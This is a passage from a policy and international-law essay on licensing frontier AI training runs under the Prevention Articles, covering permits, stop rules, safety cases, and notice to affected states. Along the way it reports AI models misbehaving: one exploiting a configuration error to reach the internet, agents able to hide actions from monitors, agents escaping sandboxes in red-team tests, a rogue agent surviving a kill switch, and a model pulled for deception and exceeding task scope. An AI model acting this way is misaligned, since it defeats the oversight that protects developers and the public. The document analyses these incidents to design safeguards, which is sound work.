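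When an operator breaks the terms of its authorization, the State of origin must take appropriate action. This can include ending the authorization and prohibiting the activity, but does not have to in every case.

### The assessment under Article 7

The authority that evaluates the company's assessment does not have to be part of the government. The United States could, for example, appoint METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. But the Commission presumed that the state would accept responsibility for the authority's conclusions, so the government could not blame METR for a careless evaluation. The government would also still have to grant the permission itself.

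Each state decides most of what a risk assessment contains, but the assessment must at least connect the risk to the harm it could cause in other states. A list of test scores would therefore not be enough. An assessor would have to explain how a model that scores well at hacking might get out of its sandbox, which systems abroad it could reach and what damage it could do to them.

The Commission quoted, as a detailed example, the nine items that the Espoo Convention requires in an environmental impact assessment. Several suit a training run well. The applicant must describe reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead, and must state its predictive methods, its assumptions and the gaps in its knowledge. Admitting a gap would be more honest than presenting a guess, such as 1 in 10,000, as a measurement.

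### A permit for the Texas run

The Texas run takes 58 days of computing. Suppose pretraining uses 70 percent of the computation, or about 40 days, and reinforcement learning uses the rest, or about 17 days. A permit could then follow this timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company applies and submits its assessment |
| 1 March | The evaluating authority confirms a risk abroad; the government notifies other states and publishes a summary |
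| 1 September | Last day for those states to reply |
| 15 September | The government permits pretraining only |
| 1 October to 10 November | Pretraining |
| 11 November to 1 December | Tests of the pretrained model |
| 3 December | The government decides on reinforcement learning |
| 6 to 23 December | Reinforcement learning, with a test of a saved copy halfway through |
| January 2028 | Final tests and a decision on internal use |

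The application would contain the planned computation, the previous model's results, a forecast of the new model's abilities, the design of the sandbox, the results of attempts to break out of it, and a list of people able to copy the weights. Some of this would be out of date by October. AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber task that models can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow about 3.4-fold in the 270 days between the application and the start of training. The permit should therefore require an updated assessment in September.

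The government would decide on authorization twice, the second time after pretraining, because the pretrained model provides evidence that no forecast can. Companies already work partly in this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the policies it compared generally provide for evaluations during training, as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development.

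Internal use needs its own authorization decision, because staff may give the model work that the tests did not include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

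The permit could cap computation, list the tools the model may use and require records that nobody can alter. It could also ban live internet access during training. That would not be an extreme demand, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) called training without live access "the responsible approach".

**Stop rules.** Some events should halt the run without waiting for a meeting:

- The monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
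- The model reaches a computer outside the sandbox.
- A test shows a dangerous ability well above the forecast.
- Somebody finds a flaw that undermines the argument for the run's safety.

The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), under which its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity. The company could restart without the government's consent after a false alarm. In the other three cases, the approved assessment would no longer describe the run, so the company should need that consent to continue.

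#### Inspectors, the public and emergencies

Article 5 requires suitable monitoring mechanisms, by which the Commission meant the inspections states usually carry out for hazardous activities. The government can set these up before it approves any training run. In Texas, inspectors could receive the company's alerts at the same time as its staff and check that repairs work. In October 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported finding an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

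Under Article 13, the government must inform the people likely to be affected, at home and abroad, and ask for their views. The Commission thought that informing people without asking their views would defeat the purpose. Customary international law probably does not require this consultation, but the timetable leaves six months for it. Most people cannot assess a sandbox, but the Commission's definition of the public includes independent experts and interest groups, who may be able to do so. Confidentiality may limit what they see.

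Article 16 requires the State of origin to develop contingency plans, in cooperation with the states at risk where appropriate. For the Texas run, a plan should name the people who can cut the network and the power, and the officials abroad who could get copies removed from foreign servers. The government should also test the plan. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware) reports that David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, cited a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

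A plan should also cover contamination. If a developer has used a misbehaving model to write training data for other models or to grade them, those models could pick up its faults. OpenAI recommends making such uses easy to trace, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

### More computation, new tools and another round of training

The Commission's examples of major changes include extra production capacity, large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity, and changes that take an activity above an allowed threshold. None involves software, but in most cases they are enough to determine whether a change is major.

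**More computation** is a major change, and so needs a new decision, if it takes the run above the limit in the permit. Any limit the government chooses will be somewhat arbitrary. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company's first framework called for tests at least every time effective computation (which also counts gains from better algorithms) doubled. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defends such short intervals, noting that one ability had fully emerged over a fivefold increase and that risk might change over a threefold one. A permit for the Texas run could set the limit 10 percent above the planned computation, to cover restarts and faulty chips.

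A limit based on ability would be better if anyone could measure ability reliably. OpenAI has proposed basing industry-wide limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing a perplexity limit.

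New tools are a major change if they let the model affect anything outside the sandbox. A calculator inside the sandbox changes little, but access to live websites or other people's servers changes the nature of the risk, even if the company adds no computation.

Another round of reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model learns to act, is usually a major change unless the permit already includes it. Repeating approved tasks within the approved limits would not need new authorization, but adding network intrusion tasks would.

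GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI cancelled its release in September 2026 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded the scope of its tasks. The company hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new training might fix the problem, which may not come from the base model. But the failed tests are new evidence about risk, and a government should want to see them before allowing the next round of training.

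### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI came close to describing a permit system in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admitted that equal rigour would be hard to achieve for AI.

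*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That definition concerns deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. A safety case is also easier to make for training than for deployment, because a company can describe the sandbox in Texas and argue that the model will stay inside it, but cannot describe everything customers will later do with the model.

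| Duty | What OpenAI proposes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission (Article 6) | Several senior leaders review the case, and each can veto the run | The government's consent, and any rule for pretraining |
| Assessment (Article 7) | A safety case, with a dissenting report by another member of staff | An evaluation for which the state answers |
| Monitoring (Article 5) | Live monitoring; the run pauses if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time | Inspection by right |
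| Action on breach (Article 6) | A plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem undermines the case | A legal penalty |
| Public information (Article 13) | Published findings after investigations of serious incidents | Information and a hearing before the run |
| Emergency plans (Article 16) | Prompt notice to affected third parties | A plan by the government |

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes most of these details. The dissenting report is a good idea that the Articles lack. Its writer must look for flaws in the argument and judge the risk independently, and the training team must respond. The reviewers with a veto include the head of safety and the chief scientist, but all of them work for the company that wants the model.

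OpenAI's guidelines are voluntary and cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies California's and the EU's legal requirements, covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, so the proposal was at least partly in use.

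On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see unreleased checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A regulator with legal powers would not need to negotiate such terms.

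A safety case can be poor even when an established system requires one, as British military aviation shows. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and fourteen people died, although contractors had prepared a safety case for it. The official review found that the work was careless and that people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) reported that audits still found the development and use of safety cases "poorly defined and understood". A government that licensed AI training would need people who could recognise a bad safety argument, whatever documents it required.

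### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be dangerous. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. A second pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

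During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. The delay is therefore a poor model for a stop rule, which ties a halt to a particular event. But it does show that a leading developer can postpone pretraining, which OpenAI's guidelines leave out.

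These pauses are the best available evidence that stop rules are practical. A developer can halt a frontier run, repair its systems and continue, and OpenAI withstood a two-week delay. A government would find it hard to argue that imposing stop rules was beyond its reasonable means.

Each company decided for itself whether the danger justified a pause and when the danger had ended. In August, OpenAI was pausing while Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but nobody had the authority to compare their evidence, and the states at risk had no say.

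A company can also change its own rules. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. A US licensing law would remove that uncertainty about American competitors, but not about foreign ones.

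### Objections to licensing

#### It would take too long

The timetable for the Texas run puts 270 days between the application and the start, and the company could well lose its lead in that time. But 184 of those days are for foreign governments to reply, and customary law probably doesn't require a fixed wait. Without that wait, the process takes 86 days, close to the 90 that the American policy on dangerous pathogen research normally allows for review. A company could also apply while it was still installing its chips.

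Even 86 days is longer than any of the 2026 pauses, and longer than the run itself. The American drug regulator takes longer still, aiming to decide on an ordinary new medicine about ten months after accepting the application, but a medicine may sell for decades, while a frontier model may be outdated within a year. Delay is therefore a strong objection to a full review of every run. The government could answer much of the objection by licensing a developer's site, sandbox and procedures once, then reviewing only what differs in the next run. This saves little time when the next model is far more capable than the last, but a slower review is easier to justify for such a model.

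#### Officials do not know enough

Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. But outside evaluators found weaknesses at OpenAI, and the Articles allow a government to use such evaluators. Article 4 also requires states to seek help from competent international organisations when necessary. Robinson proposes bringing in safety specialists from nuclear engineering and aviation, who know how to plan for failures even if they have never trained a model.

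Delegation has its own risks. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, official reviews criticised how the regulator had overseen those employees. A government that relied on AI evaluators would need enough staff of its own to question them. Any state can refuse an application it cannot evaluate, and a rich state cannot use a lack of experts as an excuse, because due diligence requires more of it.

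Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, prefers to rely on legal liability and says that unsafe laboratories should close. But deciding that a laboratory is unsafe takes the same knowledge as deciding whether to grant it a permit. Liability also comes after the harm, and an epidemic could cost more than any company can pay.

#### It would protect the leading companies

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* mentions accusations that the leading laboratories want market control rather than safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that monitoring, which it says takes 20 percent of computation, will make it harder for new developers to enter the field.

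The 20 percent is OpenAI's estimate, and it refers only to the inference computation being monitored. At $2 an hour per chip, the 17 days of reinforcement learning in Texas would cost about $83 million. Even if all of that were monitored inference, monitoring would add

0.2 × $83 million ≈ $17 million,

or about 6 percent of the $278 million for the whole run. A company that can afford the run can probably afford the monitoring. A developer that only catches up with models already on sale may not need a permit at all, because its run adds much less danger.

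The greater worry is that the government could simply adopt the rules of a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up for frontier AI by early 2027. Those three companies would then decide what evidence their future competitors had to produce. Public hearings under Article 13 would give smaller developers a chance to object. A fixed compute threshold would also burden more small developers as computing became cheaper, so the government would have to keep raising it.

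## How rules written for neighbours fit a risk to all states

The timetable for the Texas run gave foreign governments six months to reply. If the model could help somebody start an epidemic, nearly every government might expect to be asked. The Articles allow for several affected states, however distant, but the International Law Commission's commentary to Article 12 describes the activities as "most likely to involve a few States".

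### The procedure between neighbours

In the pesticide factory example, the procedure is manageable because only two governments take part. Article 4 requires both to cooperate in good faith, and the Commission expected the downstream state to contribute knowledge as well as objections. The downstream state may know best which wetland the poison would damage most. The upstream government sends its raw data and its analysis, and passes on later data as they become available.

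If either side asks for talks, the two first agree on a time frame. The Commission drew its standard of good faith partly from the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, in which Spain objected to a French hydroelectric scheme. The tribunal held that consultations must be genuine, not "mere formalities". It also recognised that a threatened state could stall the talks in bad faith, which helps explain why the upstream government may go ahead without agreement.

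Two of the Article 10 factors leave room for bargaining. The downstream state can offer to pay for protection beyond what the upstream state owes it, such as a second wall around the tanks. The downstream state's own standards also matter, so it has a weak case for demanding leak alarms if it lets its own factories run without them.

Article 11 applies when the upstream state sends no notice. That state may have assessed the factory honestly and found no risk, so the downstream state asks it for a "second look". If the upstream state still finds no risk, it must give documented reasons. If those reasons do not satisfy the downstream state, the two hold talks, and only then can the downstream state ask for a suspension. An upstream state that sends a proper notice at the start therefore avoids that request.

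Under Article 19, either side can demand a fact-finding commission. It has three members, one from each side and a chair of another nationality, and it can hear witnesses and visit the factory.

### The same procedure with 192 other states

The United Nations has 193 members, so the American government would have to notify 192 others about a run that endangered all of them.

| Step | Pesticide factory | Run that endangers every state |
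|---|---|---|
| Notice and technical file (Article 8) | 1 recipient | 192 recipients |
| Reply within six months (Article 8) | The wait ends when one state replies | The wait ends when the slowest state replies |
| Talks (Article 9) | One set | Up to 192 sets, or one conference |
| Request for suspension after no notice (Article 11) | One state | Any of 192 states |
| Fact-finding commission (Article 19) | 3 members | Up to 385 members |

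The last figure follows from a rule for disputes with several states on one side. If those states cannot agree on a common member, each may nominate its own, and the other side may then nominate the same number. With 192 states on one side, that gives 192 + 192 + 1 = 385 members, including the chair. The chair must not be a national of any party, so almost no one would be eligible if every state joined the dispute.

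When a risk is universal, the State of origin does not have to work out which States to notify. But the Commission did not explain whether to count the harm state by state or in total. Suppose an activity carried a very low probability of an epidemic that would kill 2 million of the world's 8 billion people, spread evenly across the population. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, would lose two or three. The harm would be disastrous for the world, but for Tuvalu alone it might be merely significant, and the Articles exclude a very low probability of merely significant harm. Counting the total is the better reading, because otherwise a government could ignore a danger on the ground that the harm was thinly spread.

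**The six-month wait.** The wait can end early if everyone replies, but that is unlikely with so many recipients. If each government had a 99 percent chance of replying within two months, independently of the others, the chance that all of them did so would be

0.99¹⁹² ≈ 15 percent.

In practice the State of origin would nearly always wait the full six months, and governments would be commenting on one model while developers prepared the next. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, and by 1 December AISI had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A six-month wait that began on the day of the designation would have been only half over by then. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows 2.3-fold during the wait. Notifying 192 other States of 40 frontier runs a year would also require 7,680 notices.

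**Consultations.** Holding three meetings with each of 192 governments over six months would mean 576 meetings, or more than four every working day. The American government could probably find enough diplomats, but few people could answer detailed questions about the run, and most of them would be working on it. Separate talks could also produce conflicting demands. One government might want the company to drop network intrusion from the training, while another might want to use the finished model to look for weaknesses in its own power grid.

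The Articles do not require separate talks, so states could hold a single conference, which would be more sensible. Paying for extra safety would still be harder than it is between neighbours. If the affected states wanted a further round of outside tests costing $20 million, each state's share would be only about $100,000, but every government would gain by letting the others pay.

The problem would be worse if the United States sent no notices. If each of the 192 other states asked under Article 11 for a one-week suspension during its own talks, one after another, the training run would stop for 192 weeks, or almost four years. The American government could refuse long before that, because it must suspend the run only "where appropriate" and for a reasonable period. But even a few dozen requests would come close to giving other states the veto that the Commission meant to deny them.

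**Disclosure.** Sending 192 governments the technical file on the Texas run could increase the danger, because the file might describe weaknesses in the sandbox or an unrepaired software flaw that the previous model had found. The technical file for a pesticide factory, by contrast, is unlikely to help anyone poison the river.

Article 14 lets the State of origin withhold secrets, but it must still provide as much information as it can. According to the commentary, this includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. The United States could therefore tell every government that the model might find unknown flaws in common software, how an attack using them might spread and roughly how much damage it might do, without revealing the flaws themselves.

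The exception fits less well if a flaw affects only equipment abroad. If the model found a fault in a controller used only in Portuguese pumping stations, Portugal would need the details to repair it, while the other governments would need only a general warning. The Commission did not discuss information that can safely be given to one affected state but not to the rest. Good faith would presumably allow the American government to send different information to different governments.

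### What the Court and the Institute added in 2025

The International Court of Justice faced a similar mismatch in its climate opinion. Some states argued that the duty of prevention applied only to direct cross-border harm, such as fumes drifting from one country into another, and not to a global process with countless sources. The Court rejected this argument, relying on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control. It called climate change a "quintessentially universal risk" and held that such a risk calls for a general standard of conduct.

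The Court also adapted the procedure. A state may assess the risk from greenhouse gases through general procedures that cover many activities at once, but it must still assess particularly significant projects individually. As in its 2015 judgment, the Court required states to notify and consult only where this is necessary to decide on precautions. It thought both steps "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts, but did not mention a six-month wait.

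Requiring consultation only when it is necessary could save a great deal of work in the Texas case. An American regulator does not need Tuvalu's help to assess a sandbox. It might need to know which foreign hospitals still run old software, but it could collect that information with a questionnaire.

States also have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. The Court explained that uncoordinated efforts may achieve little, and that states must try in good faith to arrive at suitable collective action, though they need not conclude a treaty. The legal scholar Caroline Foster points out in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that the United States remains bound by the customary duties even after leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change.

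Foster also discusses a declaration by two of the judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, that is relevant to whether the hazard lies in training or use. They argued that a government deciding whether to license oil production must consider the burning of the oil, because "fossil fuels are produced in order to be burned". An advocate could reply to the sceptic that companies likewise produce model weights in order to run them. The analogy works for the ordinary operation of a model, including accidents, but is weaker for crime, because very few users of a model attack a power grid, whereas every buyer of petrol burns it.

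Jutta Brunnée, a professor of law at the University of Toronto, draws two further conclusions in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). A state can breach the duty by failing to take precautions, even if no harm follows. And because states owe the duty to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*), any state can complain of a breach, even if the breach did not harm it. She thinks this should also apply to procedural duties, such as assessment, although the Court did not say so explicitly.

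Brunnée was also one of two rapporteurs for a resolution that applies the duty of prevention where there are no neighbours. The Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, adopted *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) in Rabat a month after the Court's opinion. The resolution covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and its definition of risk closely follows Article 2 of the Prevention Articles. When an assessment shows a risk to these areas, the state must take appropriate and timely measures to notify "all other States", through an international organization if suitable, and must consult them. Any state may hold it to account for a breach.

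The resolution sets no fixed waiting period and does not bind states. Its preamble refers to progressive development as well as clarification, so it does not purely record existing law. But it shows that experienced international lawyers did not consider a duty to notify everyone absurd.

The Institute's resolution does not cover frontier AI. In the resolution, "environment" means natural elements such as water, air and living things, and the harm must occur outside national territory. A hospital, a power grid or a patient is normally inside some state's territory, so neither the resolution nor the Prevention Articles fully fit the AI cases. The harm would occur inside states' territory, as the Prevention Articles expect, but in as many states as the resolution has recipients.

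### Whether the environmental reasoning carries over

The Court's refusal to limit the duty of care to direct cross-border cases is the easiest part of its reasoning to apply to AI training. A state's duty to its neighbour is no weaker because the state also endangers 191 others. This reasoning is not specific to environmental harm, but an advocate must first show that the duty covers the harm in question, such as deaths from an epidemic.

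It would be a stretch to treat every threat to health as environmental harm. An advocate might argue that an epidemic qualifies, because the Court repeated a passage from its 1996 opinion saying that the environment represents "the very health of human beings". But the Court used that passage to explain why the environment matters. A modified bird flu would harm the environment directly if it spread among wild birds. A cyberattack on a hospital would be even harder to classify as environmental harm than an epidemic.

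The standard of care is harder to transfer to AI. The Court called the standard for climate change stringent partly because the science had "indisputably established" the risk. The UN's climate panel has assessed that evidence for decades, and governments approve its summaries line by line. Frontier AI has nothing comparable, and experts disagree widely about the chance of disaster. Precaution partly compensates for this, because the Court held that a state must not disregard plausible indications of risk. It might justify an assessment and a notice for the Texas run, but it does not establish an equally stringent standard for every frontier run.

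The duty to cooperate is the weakest part of the analogy. The Court inferred it from what states had done and accepted on the environment, including a long series of treaties. On AI, states have issued declarations and held dialogues. A sceptic can fairly say that the Court would need similar evidence before announcing a duty to cooperate on frontier models.

AI is easier to handle than climate change in one respect, because only a few states host frontier training and they can act without first dividing the burden among two hundred countries. Every state contributes to climate change, so governments have spent thirty years arguing over who should cut emissions first.

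### Notice through an international body

The smallest change would be for the State of origin to send one notice to an international body, which would pass it on to all other states. The Commission accepted this method for exchanging information under Article 12 when the information might affect many states, and the Institute's resolution extends it to notice before an activity starts. Under Article 8, the Commission assumed that states would normally use diplomatic channels but left them free to choose the method.

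The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, adopted within months of the Chernobyl disaster, offers a template for emergencies. The state where the accident happens notifies the states it may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention lists what to report, including the time and place, the assumed cause, how the release may develop and the protective measures taken. A notice about an escaped model could include much of the same information, along with how to recognise a copy and whom to contact to shut it down. The commentary to Article 16 also recommends national contact points. If Australia and the United States had set these up, OpenAI would not have had to send its report of the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tips.

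A notice before training would need different contents, such as the planned computation, the dangerous abilities the company expects, how harm might occur, and the precautions. The international body would also need a mandate. The Commission noted that an international organization can help only as far as its constitution allows, and the Articles do not oblige such an organization to respond to a request.

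This repair requires few resources and respects every at-risk state's right to be informed. But it does little to help a government that receives forty notices a year and has nobody able to assess them.

### A standing assessment panel

A panel of experts could make that judgment for all of them. Article 19 provides for independent fact-finding, but only once a dispute has arisen. The Espoo Convention lets a state ask for an expert inquiry earlier, when two governments disagree about whether a project is likely to cause significant harm across a border. Romania requested an inquiry into Ukraine's canal through the Danube delta, and nearly two years later, in 2006, the experts unanimously found that significant harm was likely.

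A panel for AI would therefore have to exist before the first application. Like a licensing authority, it could avoid repeating a full review for every run, as the Court allowed with general procedures for greenhouse gases. If other governments had 30 days to comment on the panel's summary, the wait in the Texas timetable would fall from 184 days to 30, and the time from application to start would fall from 270 days to 116. The panel would advise but could not forbid a run, in keeping with the Commission's refusal of a veto.

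It could also ease the problem of secrecy, because fifteen people under strict rules could read a file that would be dangerous in the hands of 192 governments. Nuclear inspectors already see sensitive plants on similar terms. But a frontier model is a commercial and military asset, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let an expert nominated by the other study its developers' security. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its task is to summarise research, and it has no right to inspect training runs.

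A possible compromise is a panel that works in the State of origin, under its secrecy laws, and includes experts from countries that both rivals trust. A panel is the most useful of the three repairs but also the hardest to obtain, because even this version would need the hosts' agreement.

### Agreement among the states that host frontier training

The United States and China could cover most frontier training runs by themselves. In September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. Both governments promised a further exchange in or by November.

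In a speech that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that he expected the two to share best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected the dialogue to advance in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November.

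The results of that meeting are unclear. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish these guardrails, but no published text seems to define them. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

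By late November 2026 the dialogue existed, but neither government seems to have published rules for the channel, a definition of an incident or any record of its use. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Relations remain tense. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China opposed them.

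Even if the channel works as Bessent described, it will meet only some of the Articles' requirements. A warning about an incident corresponds to the emergency notice in Article 17. Sharing methods for testing models before release is useful, but Article 8 would require the State of origin to give notice of a particular training run before authorizing it. Neither government has so far announced a commitment to give such notice.

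An agreement between two states that host frontier training has advantages. Their governments can meet quickly, both have experts, and each can offer the other the restraint it asks for in return. Article 10 also considers the standards that an affected state applies to comparable activities at home. This factor works well between the two, since China could hardly demand precautions in Texas that it did not require in Hangzhou. But two leading states might tolerate a risk because both profit from it, while most of the potential victims live elsewhere. A developer could also avoid the agreement by renting computers in a third country.

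Governments have widened such agreements before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, then opened it to all states, and more than a hundred joined. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, so the treaty restrained only the states that accepted it.

A similar path for AI would begin with the United States and China, then add other host states, and then a duty to notify the states at risk. The last step would be difficult because Trump, as quoted by VOA, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But passing on a warning is not regulation and would need no inspectors or permits. As announced, the channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so it would not have carried a warning to Australia about the Medicare breach. The two governments could send a copy of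 each incident report, without the dangerous details, to a UN office that forwards it to every state at risk.
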